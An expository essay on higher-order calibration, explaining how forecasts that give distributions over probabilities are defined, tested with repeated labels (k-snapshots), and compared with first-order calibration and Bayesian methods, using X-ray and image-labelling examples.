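# Higher-order calibration: forecasts that give a distribution over probabilities, and the decisions they support

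## What calibration of a single probability guarantees, and what it leaves out

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible event, such as rain tomorrow or a borrower's default. Calibration is the standard test of whether such numbers can be taken literally. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. But a single probability doesn't show whether the forecaster is unsure because the outcome really is open or because the forecaster knows too little about it. Higher-order calibration addresses this by extending the test to forecasts that give a distribution over what the probability might be. Such forecasts can distinguish "certainly 50%" from "either 0% or 100%, at even odds", although both average to 50%. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) introduced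 the notion for machine-learning models, but it doesn't require the forecaster to be a machine.

The ordinary calibration test for single probabilities is called first-order calibration, to distinguish it from higher-order calibration. What higher-order calibration adds is easiest to see once we know what the first-order test does and doesn't guarantee.

### Cases, outcomes and true probabilities

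Here x denotes a case, meaning everything on record about it that a forecaster could use, and y denotes its outcome, which is 1 or 0. In the running example of Ahdritz and colleagues, x is an X-ray scan of a bone that may need a cast, and y is one doctor's reading of the scan, 1 if that doctor calls for a cast and 0 if not. Doctors can disagree about the same scan, so each scan has some probability that y = 1, equal to the share of all doctors who would call for a cast.

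That share is the scan's true probability, written f*(x). In general, f*(x) is the probability that y = 1 given everything that x records. (With more than two possible outcomes, it becomes a list of probabilities, one per outcome, but this section needs only two outcomes.) The true probability is the best forecast anyone could make from that record, so it depends on the scan as well as the bone. For example, f* may be 0.5 for a blurred scan of a wrist and 1 for a sharp scan of the same wrist.

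We never observe the true probability f*(x), only outcomes. When a doctor reads a scan with true probability 0.7, the result is a 1 or a 0. We therefore can't directly apply the obvious standard for a forecaster, which is closeness to f*. Gopalan and Hu (2025) start from this obstacle in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, and describe two substitutes. One is calibration, and the other is a penalty, or loss, that depends on the forecast and the outcome.

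### Calibration is a property of groups

A forecaster f gives each case a number f(x). All the cases that receive the same number form a level set. First-order calibration requires that within every level set the outcomes occur as often as the forecast probability. In symbols, for every value v that the forecaster ever gives,

E[ y | f(x) = v ] = v.

The expected outcome at x is the true probability f*(x), so calibration also means that the mean of f*(x) over the level set equals v. Calibration doesn't constrain how the individual values of f*(x) are spread around that mean.

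Suppose a forecaster has rated 1,000 scans, using only three different numbers:

| Forecast | Scans given this forecast | Scans with a call for a cast | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |

This forecaster is calibrated, setting aside the chance variation in any finite sample. If only 140 of the 200 scans in the last row had led to a call for a cast, it would not be calibrated, because it would have forecast 0.9 for scans where the frequency was 0.7. The repair would be to forecast 0.7 for such scans from now on. In the lecture notes *Uncertain*, Roth proves that this repair lowers the average squared error by exactly the average squared gap it closes. Here the reduction would be 0.2² on a fifth of the scans, or 0.008 averaged over all of them.

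Models rarely output exactly the same number twice, so in practice a level set is usually a band of forecasts. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of all scans with a forecast between 0.60 and 0.65. Wider bands are easier to check because each contains more outcomes, but each check then averages over a more varied mix of cases.

Now consider a second forecaster who never looks at the scans and always gives 0.42. This forecaster has one level set, which contains all 1,000 scans in the table. Of those, 420 led to a call for a cast, so the frequency is 0.42 and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu make the same observation about any forecaster that always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. The true probability f* is also perfectly calibrated, as are many forecasts in between.

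Two calibrated forecasters can therefore disagree about the same scan. A scan in the bottom row gets 0.9 from the first forecaster and 0.42 from the second, and both are calibrated because each number describes the average of a different group. Calibration does not determine which of them is right about that scan. This is why Roth treats the test as a "sanity check", since passing it proves little, although failing it proves that a forecaster has not found f*.

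A group average can also hide important differences between subgroups. Suppose that half of the 400 scans in the middle row are of children, and that 160 of those 200 lead to a call for a cast, compared with 40 of the 200 scans of adults. The row still shows 200 out of 400. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that forecasts also be calibrated within each subgroup on a list. It would catch this failure if the list included age groups, but it cannot catch failures in subgroups that are not listed.

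Gopalan and Hu organise their survey around a comparison between the real world and a second world in which the forecasts are correct. In the second world, a coin that lands heads with probability f(x) decides the outcome of each case x. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (forecast, outcome) have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Anyone who sees only those pairs may therefore treat the forecasts as true probabilities, which is also why people can take a calibrated forecast at face value in many decisions. The comparison leaves out the scans themselves, and so any differences between scans that share a forecast.

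### Losses that reward the true probability

The base-rate forecaster is calibrated and close to useless, and the second substitute, loss, picks this up. Write ℓ(y, q) for the loss when the forecast is q and the outcome is y. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

L(p, q) = p·ℓ(1, q) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, q).

A loss is proper if, for every p, no forecast has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. A forecaster who wants to keep a strictly proper loss low has no reason to shade the number up or down, and Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend such rules because they encourage honest forecasts. (They write in terms of scores to maximize, where the machine-learning papers minimize losses. The difference is a minus sign.)

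Some sensible-looking penalties reward exaggeration over honest forecasting. One example is the distance |y − q| between the outcome y and the forecast q. If the true probability is 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3.

Squaring the distance fixes the problem. The Brier loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied here by four for convenience: ℓ(y, q) = 4(y − q)². A forecast that is off by Δ has an expected loss 4Δ² higher than that of the true probability, so only the true probability minimizes expected loss. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.84 and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.

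The other loss that matters below is the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. It converts the forecast into a yes-or-no call by picking the likelier outcome, then assigns 1 to a wrong call and 0 to a right one. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* that the loss is proper only if this conversion is built in. Even then it is not strictly proper, because if the true probability is 0.7, for example, every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same call and the same expected loss of 0.3.

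Even a forecaster who knows f*(x) incurs some loss, because the outcome can still go either way. This expected loss, as a function of the true probability p, is the entropy function of the loss, G(p) = L(p, p). For the scaled Brier loss, it is 4p(1 − p). For the 0-1 loss, it is min(p, 1 − p), because the forecaster predicts the likelier outcome and is wrong when the other one occurs.

| True probability p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
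|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0-1 entropy, min(p, 1 − p) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both functions are zero when the outcome is certain and largest when its probability is one half. The factor of four gives the Brier function a maximum of 1, the same as the better-known Shannon entropy measured in bits, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that the Brier and Shannon curves never differ by more than 0.15. The Brier curve is a smooth arch, while the 0-1 curve is two straight lines that meet at the peak.

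The entropy function of a proper loss is always concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the reason. For a fixed forecast q, the expected loss L(p, q) is a straight line in p. The entropy at p is the lowest value that any of these lines takes there, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave. Conversely, every concave function is the entropy function of some proper loss, a fact that Ahdritz and colleagues use, drawing on work by Gneiting and Raftery.

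Because Brier entropy is concave, the entropy of a group's average probability can be higher than the average entropy of its members, but never lower. For example, two scans with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 each have an entropy of 0.64, but their average probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1.

On a calibrated level set, the average loss equals the entropy of the forecast, whatever the individual true probabilities are. On the 1,000 scans, the forecaster who uses three probabilities has an average Brier loss of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.616, while the one who always gives 0.42 has an average of about 0.97. Their average 0-1 losses are 0.26 and 0.42. The loss therefore separates an informative calibrated forecaster from an uninformative one, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.616 a better reader of the same scans could remove.

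### Two scenarios behind one forecast of 50%

Now look only at scans that all receive a forecast of 0.5. Ahdritz and colleagues describe two ways in which this can come about.

In scenario 1, every one of these scans is ambiguous. Half of all doctors would call for a cast, so f*(x) = 0.5 for each scan. The forecaster's prediction equals the true probability, and nobody could do better from the same images.

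Scenario 2 is a mixture of clear cases. For half of the scans, every doctor would call for a cast, so f*(x) = 1. For the other half, none would, so f*(x) = 0. The images contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, but this forecaster has not learned to do so and gives every scan 0.5.

Both forecasters are perfectly first-order calibrated. The mean of f*(x) over the level set is 0.5 in both scenarios, because every value is 0.5 in scenario 1, while half the values are 0 and half are 1 in scenario 2. The average losses are also equal, at 1 for the scaled Brier loss and 0.5 for the 0-1 loss. Yet a forecaster who knew f* would still lose as much in scenario 1 and would lose nothing in scenario 2. More generally, Gopalan and Hu state that a large squared loss may mean that nature is random, or that nature is deterministic and too complicated for the forecaster, and that minimizing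 the loss does not reveal which.

If the scans arrive at random from a large pool and one doctor reads each, the outcomes vary in the same way in both scenarios. In scenario 2 the next scan is equally likely to be a clear yes or a clear no, so for the forecaster it is like a coin toss, just as in scenario 1. A thousand scans give about 500 calls for a cast in either scenario, with the same chance variation around that figure.

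The same ambiguity arises in predicting people's reactions. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how viewers feel about Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* and gives even odds to contentment and sadness. Half the viewers might see a peaceful river and feel content while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad, or every viewer might be torn between the two feelings. The forecast is calibrated in both cases, but finding out which kind of viewer is looking would help only in the first.

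The parallel with the X-rays holds only if a case is a viewer together with the painting. If the case is the painting alone, its true probability is 0.5 in both populations, so f* doesn't capture the difference between them. We have to define a case and what its record contains before we can ask which scenario holds.

A specialist's opinion or a better model would resolve the scans in scenario 2 but would not help with those in scenario 1, so a hospital with a 50% forecast would want to know which scenario it faces. A forecaster could try to tell the hospital by putting all the weight on 0.5 in scenario 1 and half the weight on each of 0 and 1 in scenario 2. But nothing stops the forecaster from issuing either distribution in either scenario, and a record with one outcome per scan fits both equally well. This leaves open whether a forecaster can identify the scenario in a way that evidence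 could show to be wrong.

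## When a distribution over probabilities is calibrated

The scans given a 50% forecast have a different distribution of true probabilities in each of the two X-ray scenarios. Ahdritz and colleagues judge a higher-order forecast by whether it matches that distribution. A forecast that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1 is therefore right in scenario 2 and wrong in scenario 1.

### The exact definition

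A higher-order forecaster F gives each case x a distribution F(x) over the possible values of its true probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, and for ten possible outcomes, it is a distribution over lists of ten probabilities. The average of F(x) is the mean forecast, the single forecast that an ordinary forecaster would give.

The level set of x, written [x], contains every case that receives the same distribution as x. Two scans can both have a mean forecast of 0.5 but be in different level sets, if one distribution puts all its weight on 0.5 and the other puts half on 0 and half on 1.

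Now draw a case at random from [x], with each kind of case as likely to come up as it is common in the population, and note its true probability. The distribution of that number is the true mixture, f*([x]), which the papers call the Bayes mixture. The forecaster is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

F(x) = f*([x]).

If a forecast is higher-order calibrated, its mean is first-order calibrated, because equal distributions have equal means. The converse is false, because distributions with the same mean can have very different shapes.

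A calibrated forecast matches the whole distribution of true probabilities among the cases that receive it, so any statistic we compute from the forecast also holds for those cases. For example, if the forecast puts 30% of its weight on values above 0.9, then 30% of the scans that receive it have a true probability above 0.9.

### How far a forecast is from the truth

No forecaster trained on finite data will match the true mixture exactly, so Ahdritz and colleagues also define an approximate version. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that weight must move to turn one distribution into the other. They measure each move by the L1 distance between the two probability vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, a move from p to q changes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by |p − q| each, so its length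 is 2|p − q|. The longest possible move, from a certain "no" to a certain "yes", has length 2.

Suppose a forecast puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8. Of the scans that receive it, 60% have a true probability of 0.2 and 40% have a true probability of 0.9. The plan with the smallest average change in probability leaves the weight on 0.2 where it is, moves 0.4 of the weight from 0.8 to 0.9, and moves the remaining 0.1 from 0.8 to 0.2. That average is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.10, which makes the Wasserstein distance 0.20.

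A forecaster is ε-higher-order calibrated if this distance is at most ε on every level set:

W₁(F(x), f*([x])) ≤ ε for every x.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the two distributions are, while a measure of their overlap would treat near misses as total failures. For example, a distribution with all its weight on 0.50 has no overlap with one that has all its weight on 0.51, but the Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.02.

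The next table gives the distances for three forecasts, each issued to every scan in the 50% group.

| Forecast for every scan | Scenario 1: all true probabilities are 0.5 | Scenario 2: half are 0, half are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three have a mean forecast of 0.5, so they are first-order calibrated in both scenarios. The even spread is wrong in both, though it may look like a modest way to admit ignorance. It implies that a fifth of the scans have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but all of them do in scenario 1 and none do in scenario 2.

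The mean forecast can be off by at most ε/2, and when ε is small, ranges read off the forecast remain nearly right. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a range holds a share 1 − α of the forecast's weight, then the range widened by an L1 distance of δ contains the true probability for at least a share 1 − α − ε/δ of the level set. For example, suppose ε is 0.02 and a forecast has 95% of its weight between 0.6 and 0.8. Widening the range by 0.1 on each side makes δ = 0.2, so at least 85% of the scans have a true probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The proof uses the moving plan with the shortest average move. If that average is ε, at most a share ε/δ of the weight can move further than δ.

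The bound must hold on every level set, a simplification that Ahdritz and colleagues say could be relaxed to most level sets. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the error over all cases. Its forecaster reports only a mean m and a variance σ², and the error is the average gap in the mean plus the average gap in the mean square. For the scans with a 50% forecast, the correct mean is 1/2 in both scenarios, but the correct variance is 0 in scenario 1 and 1/4 in scenario 2.

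A mean and a variance don't determine a distribution, however. In a group of scans with no clear cases, half might have a true probability of 0.3 and half 0.7. In another group, 84% might have a true probability of 0.5 and the rest might be clear cases, 8% with a true probability of 0 and 8% with 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so the same report is correct for both, although the Wasserstein distance between their distributions is 0.43.

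### What passes and what fails

In an example pool of scans, 40% have a true probability of 0.1, 40% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.9. A forecaster who never looks at the scans could forecast this mixture for every one of them. Because every scan gets the same forecast, the whole pool is the only level set, and its true mixture matches the forecast exactly. This forecaster is perfectly higher-order calibrated, and so is one who knows each scan's true probability and puts all the weight on it.

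Calibration of either order therefore doesn't measure how informative a forecaster is. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that a forecaster is equivalent to a partition of the cases into classes, with a value for each class. Higher-order calibration determines the values once the partition is fixed, but it provides no basis for choosing one partition over another.

Higher-order calibration makes a forecaster's lack of information visible. An ordinary base-rate forecaster would give every scan in this pool a probability of 0.42, which doesn't show whether the scans differ. The higher-order forecaster has to report the spread from 0.1 to 0.9, which shows how much a better reader of the scans could still find out.

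A forecaster who knows every true probability reports no spread, even for scans on which doctors disagree. But a forecast without spread can be completely wrong. If every doctor would call for a cast on every scan, a forecaster who puts all the weight on a probability of 0 is at distance 2, the maximum. Ahdritz and colleagues use a forecaster like this, certain of the wrong class, as a counterexample to judging forecasts only by the amount of uncertainty they report, because it correctly reports no uncertainty.

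A forecast can also have the right mean and the wrong spread, like the two entries of 1 in the table. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a weaker condition that these forecasts meet, called epistemic calibration. It requires that, among all cases given the same distribution, the frequency of the outcome equals the distribution's mean.

Hoarau's condition is stronger than ordinary calibration. Suppose that the forecasts for 200 scans put all their weight on 0.5, and the forecasts for another 200 put half on 0 and half on 1. Both groups have a mean forecast of 0.5. If 120 scans in the first group and 80 in the second lead to a call for a cast, the overall frequency is also 0.5, so the forecasts pass an ordinary test based on the mean. They fail Hoarau's condition, which checks each group separately, because the group frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4.

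Hoarau also writes the condition in terms of the forecast's variance, but this form constrains only the mean. It requires the average squared gap between a probability drawn from the forecast and the observed frequency to equal the forecast's variance. For a forecast with mean m and an observed frequency r, that average is always the variance plus (r − m)², so the condition holds exactly when r = m. A forecaster can therefore put half the weight on 0 and half on 1 for scans that are all ambiguous and still count as epistemically calibrated.

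### Why the guarantee is an average

Each scan has a single true probability. If a forecast had to be right about each scan separately, it would have to put all its weight on that number, and only a forecaster who knew f* could do that. Ahdritz and colleagues say that averaging over the level set is in a sense inevitable, because the forecaster doesn't distinguish between the cases in it.

In scenario 2, for example, a patient with an obvious fracture gets a forecast with half the weight on 0 and half on 1. The forecast is calibrated, but the true probability for this patient's scan is 1. The spread describes the group of scans the forecaster can't tell apart, so the patient learns only that the scan came from a mixed group.

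Peale and colleagues accept the same limit in their study of when to consult an expert. Choosing the best action for each case would require knowing f*, so they compare their method with the best policy that takes the same action on all cases with the same forecast.

The average also depends on which cases the forecaster sees. Peale and colleagues define calibration relative to the population a forecaster meets in use, which may differ from the training population. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated in scenario 2 and then moves to a clinic where all the scans that receive its 50% forecast are ambiguous. Half of the readings still call for a cast, so an ordinary calibration check gives the same result. But the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and the true mixture rises from 0 to 1.

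### Coarser groups make a different claim

As with single probabilities, exact level sets are rarely practical, so Ahdritz and colleagues define calibration relative to any partition of the cases, with level sets as the standard choice. In an experiment on pictures of ten kinds of object, they could not feasibly find the exact level sets, so they grouped the pictures by the most likely kind and by that kind's forecast probability, using ten equal bins from 0 to 1. This gave 100 classes.

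Ciosek and colleagues show that without some added structure of this sort, no method can estimate the calibration error with a worst-case inaccuracy that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They consider populations in which every true probability is 0 or 1, and a forecaster who reports a mean m and always gives the largest variance that mean allows, m(1 − m). In this case their second-order error is twice the first-order error, so an earlier proof that first-order calibration is untestable without such structure also applies to second-order calibration. Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the reported numbers, which smooths out the differences between neighbouring forecasts.

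With a coarser partition, a forecaster can be calibrated while distinguishing fewer cases. For example, a class might contain 400 scans, of which 200 are ambiguous, 100 are a clear "yes" and 100 are a clear "no". Its true mixture has half the weight on 0.5, a quarter on 0 and a quarter on 1. A forecaster who gives this mixture to all 400 scans is calibrated on the class, but the forecast doesn't show which 200 scans a specialist could settle.

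A better forecaster can even have a larger measured error. Suppose another forecaster separates the two kinds, putting all the weight on 0.5 for the ambiguous scans and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear ones. This forecaster is exactly right on both of its own level sets, but each of its two forecasts has an error of 0.5 when measured against the mixture for all 400 scans. Averaging the 400 forecasts before comparing them with the mixture would remove this error, but it would also remove the error of a forecaster who had swapped the two kinds and was wrong about every scan. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which partition it refers to.

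### Is this what people mean by epistemic uncertainty?

The spread of a calibrated forecast measures how much the true probability varies among cases that the forecaster treats alike. Ahdritz and colleagues attribute a forecaster's epistemic uncertainty to this grouping of cases that may differ. But "epistemic uncertainty" often refers to something else, such as doubt about a model's parameters or about inputs unlike any in the training data.

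The first of these underlies an objection by Jessica (2024) in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. From a Bayesian point of view, a distribution over probabilities expresses what someone knows about unknown parameters. She argues that we can't check it by drawing samples because "there is no such distribution beyond our conception of it". In the comments, a co-author of the higher-order calibration paper replied that we can often estimate the true probability of a case. For example, several people can label the same case independently, or a small model can learn from a large one that we can query as often as needed.

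The reply shows that a higher-order forecast has something to match, but this can differ from what a Bayesian has in mind. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and a forecaster who has seen very little of its output thinks that the true probability is either 0.3 for every image or 0.7 for every image. Equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7 seem reasonable. If the answer turns out to be 0.3, the true mixture has all its weight there and the forecast is at distance 0.4. The forecaster was unsure about a single probability shared by all the images, so the spread in the forecast did not correspond to any variation among them.

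A Bayesian could correctly answer that the same forecast would be calibrated across many hospitals, half with each kind of scanner, but that is a different population. The mean forecast of 0.5 is also wrong at this hospital, so the forecast fails ordinary calibration too. Both kinds of calibration test whether forecasts fit a particular population, and a sensible belief based on little evidence can fail either test.

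Ahdritz and colleagues reply that treating epistemic uncertainty as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is is sometimes reasonable but not always justifiable. Their definition allows for epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs too. Scenario 2 supports them, because the scans its forecaster hasn't learned to separate can be entirely ordinary. However, this doesn't extend the guarantee to unfamiliar inputs. If a very rare kind of scan gets the same forecast as many common ones, it has almost no weight in their shared level set, so the forecast can be badly wrong about the rare scans and still be very nearly calibrated. Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting such inputs among their open questions.

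### The Bayesian guarantee

Bayesian methods already produce higher-order forecasts. They start with a prior distribution over possible models and update it on data. The posterior distribution over models gives a distribution over probabilities for each case. An ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task, does something similar if we treat each member's prediction as one possible value of the true probability.

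A consistency theorem, such as Doob's, usually links a Bayesian forecast to the world. As Ahdritz and colleagues summarise it, if the class of models is well specified, meaning that it contains f*, and we can carry out the Bayesian calculation at least approximately, the posterior concentrates around f* as the data grow. In the limit, the forecast for each case puts all its weight on the true probability, so it is higher-order calibrated with no spread. The theorem doesn't establish that the spread matches anything before the limit is reached.

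It also offers no protection if the class leaves out f*, which is often difficult or impossible to check. Suppose each scan may show either, both or neither of two features, and all four combinations are equally common. Every doctor calls for a cast if exactly one feature is present, and none does otherwise. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, cannot separate these two groups with any choice of weights. The best it can do is give every scan 0.5. As data accumulate, a Bayesian version of the model concentrates more and more of its probability on 0.5, until all of it is there. But this is really scenario 2, and the model's distribution is at distance 1 from the true mixture.

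Hoarau's experiments show a milder form of this. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data for which a straight line was the best boundary between the classes. On a harder set of photographs, it had the second-largest error of the six methods suited to the test, after random forests, which average many decision trees. Hoarau's condition concerns only means, so the good result doesn't establish that the spread was right. Higher-order calibration also requires the means to match, so the poor result is evidence that the method lacked it on the photographs.

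Hoarau also discusses a 2026 position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who argue that common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they miss bias. In the example with two features, all the models that remain plausible make the same mistake, so a comparison with the true mixture reveals it but the disagreement among the models doesn't.

Higher-order calibration requires no assumptions about the form of f* or how cases arise, so we can use it to judge any higher-order forecaster, including a misspecified Bayesian one. However, it doesn't guarantee learning. A forecaster with a single level set can stay calibrated forever without improving, whereas a consistent Bayesian method eventually finds f*. The definition also refers to true probabilities, which nobody observes. To test forecasts on data, Ahdritz and colleagues use kth-order calibration, which replaces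 each true probability with k independent outcomes for the same case.

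## What repeated outcomes reveal

We can distinguish the two X-ray scenarios with two independent readings of each scan, but not with one, however many scans we collect.

### One reading per scan

Suppose each scan with a 50% forecast appears once in the data, with one doctor's reading. The readings are then like separate tosses of a fair coin, whether every scan is ambiguous (scenario 1) or half are a clear yes and half a clear no (scenario 2). Any sequence of n readings has probability 1/2ⁿ in both scenarios, so a test based on the readings that accepts scenario 1 in 95% of datasets when scenario 1 is true also accepts it in 95% of datasets when scenario 2 is true.

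If we pick a scan at random from a group and ask one doctor, the reading is 1 with probability E[p], where p is the scan's true probability. All mixtures with the same mean therefore produce the same distribution of single readings.

Letting the test see the scans doesn't help in general. Suppose we toss a fair coin once for every possible scan, and all doctors give the resulting answer whenever they see that scan. This is a version of scenario 2, but to an observer who never sees the same scan twice, its data look exactly like data from scenario 1. So a test that recognises scenario 1 in 95% of datasets will also mistake scenario 2 for scenario 1 95% of the time, averaged over all such versions of scenario 2. An observer might still find a pattern in the scans that predicts the readings, which would show that the scans are not all ambiguous. But failing to find a pattern doesn't show that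 there is none. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result of this kind, that with one response per input we can't tell how close a model is to the true probabilities unless we make assumptions about them.

### Two readings per scan

Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a second independent opinion on each scan removes the difficulty. The table shows how often each possible pair of readings occurs in both scenarios, and in a group whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

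| Pair of readings | Scenario 1: all 0.5 | Scenario 2: half 0, half 1 | Even spread from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A single scan on which the two doctors disagree rules out scenario 2. If scenario 1 is true, such a scan will almost certainly appear within the first ten, because the chance that the doctors agree on all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

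Pairs also measure the situations in between. Two readings of a scan with true probability p are both 1 with probability p², so the frequency of 11 in a group is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the mean m gives the variance of the true probabilities:

Var(p) = P(11) − m².

This is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 in scenario 1, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 in scenario 2, and 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 for the even spread.

The two readings of any given scan are independent, yet in scenario 2 they always agree. The first reading shows which kind of scan it is, and so settles the second. Johnson and colleagues build their method on this effect, which they compare to cheating in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer gains from a look at someone else's paper, while one who knows it gains nothing. Their model predicts two responses to the same question and may see the first before it predicts the second. If P(1)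 is its forecast for the first reading and P(1 | 1) is its forecast for the second after a first reading of 1, the amount of cheating is

P(1) × (P(1 | 1) − P(1)).

In scenario 2, a calibrated model moves from 0.5 to 1 after seeing a 1, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In scenario 1 it stays at 0.5, which gives 0. These results equal the two variances. Johnson and colleagues prove that any model calibrated on pairs also has the correct means, variances and covariances of the true probabilities, and that every correct set of these corresponds to exactly one calibrated forecast of pairs.

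The method extends to outcomes with many possible values, such as written answers. Suppose a model is asked to say something about digit 5641 of π. It may give the answer "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because it knows the digit but an expert might just as well say that the digit is odd. Seeing one expert's answer helps the model predict the next expert's answer in the first case, but not in the second, where the model is unsure only which remark the expert will choose.

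Pairs of outcomes from a whole group can also change what we conclude about one member. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes a large set of coins, each tossed twice. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails occur equally often, almost every coin must be nearly fair. A coin that landed heads twice is then probably fair too, although its own record suggests that it always lands heads.

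### From pairs to k-snapshots

A k-snapshot consists of k outcomes drawn independently from the true probability for the same case. The order of the outcomes carries no information, so when each outcome is 0 or 1, we can record a snapshot as the share of 1s, which is one of the k + 1 numbers 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1.

Any mixture π of probabilities implies a distribution of snapshots, which Ahdritz and colleagues call its kth-order projection, proj_k(π). One can sample from it by drawing a probability p from π, drawing k outcomes that are each 1 with probability p, and recording the share of 1s. If π is the true mixture of a level set, this amounts to picking a scan from the level set and asking k doctors about it.

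A forecaster g that predicts snapshots is kth-order calibrated if, for every x,

g(x) = proj_k(f*([x])).

In the approximate version, the Wasserstein distance between the two sides is at most ε on every level set. The right-hand side is the distribution of snapshots in the level set, so we can estimate it from data without observing a true probability.

When k = 1, the share of 1s is either 0 or 1, so its distribution depends only on the mean, and the condition is first-order calibration. Johnson and colleagues studied the condition for k = 2. A forecaster that meets the condition for one k also meets it for every smaller k, because removing a random reading from a snapshot of five, for example, leaves a snapshot of four. As k grows, the share of 1s approaches the true probability of the case, and the condition approaches full higher-order calibration.

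We can also test a forecaster that was never designed to predict snapshots, such as an ensemble, by projecting its forecast F(x) in the same way and comparing the result with the observed snapshots. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that projection never increases the Wasserstein distance between two mixtures, so the error in the full forecast is at least as large as the error on snapshots. For example, suppose every scan is ambiguous and a forecaster puts half the weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. This forecast implies that all pairs of readings agree, but half of them actually disagree. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 for pairs and 1 for the full distributions.

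A good match is weaker evidence, because the full distance can exceed the distance on k-snapshots by as much as the number of classes divided by √k. With two classes and two readings, that gap can reach 1.41 out of a maximum distance of 2, so a forecast can match the pairs perfectly and still be far from the true mixture.

### How close k outcomes come to the whole distribution

Suppose a forecaster predicts k-snapshots perfectly, and we read its distribution over shares as if it were a distribution over true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the higher-order calibration error is then at most

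ℓ / (2√k),

where ℓ is the number of classes, meaning possible outcomes. If the snapshot forecast itself has an error of ε, the bound becomes ε + ℓ/(2√k).

The proof compares the true mixture with its own projection. Any plan for moving the weight from one to the other, called a coupling, gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between them. The proof uses the coupling that pairs each case's true probabilities with the shares in a snapshot of that case.

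Let q be the true probability of one class for the case. The number of outcomes in that class, out of k, has a binomial distribution with variance kq(1 − q), so the class's share of the outcomes has variance q(1 − q)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. The average absolute deviation of a quantity is never larger than its standard deviation, so on average the share differs from q by at most 1/(2√k). Adding this up over the ℓ classes gives the bound. If the forecast also differs from the projection by ε, the triangle inequality adds ε to the bound.

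With two classes the bound is 1/√k, or 0.5 for four readings and 0.1 for a hundred. Ahdritz and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object, with at least 50 labels each. For ten classes and 50 labels per photograph, the bound is 10/(2√50), or about 0.71. This is looser than necessary, because the bound allows every class a probability near one half, while the ten probabilities must add up to 1. Applying this constraint with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces ℓ/(2√k) with √((ℓ − 1)/k), which is about 0.42 here and leaves the two-class bound unchanged.

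The actual error depends on the mixture. In scenario 2 it is zero for every k, because the readings in each snapshot all agree and their share equals the true probability. In scenario 1 with four readings, the shares scatter around 0.5 and the error is 0.375, not far below the bound of 0.5.

This error always makes the forecast too wide. The variance of the shares is

Var(share) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k,

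so chance in the readings adds to the real variation among cases. With one reading per scan, half the shares are 0 and half are 1 in both scenarios, so ambiguous scans look like a mixture of clear ones. With two readings, the shares in scenario 1 have a variance of 1/8, although the true probabilities don't vary at all. Anyone who took these shares literally would overestimate how much a better reader of the scans could find out.

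### k outcomes give k moments

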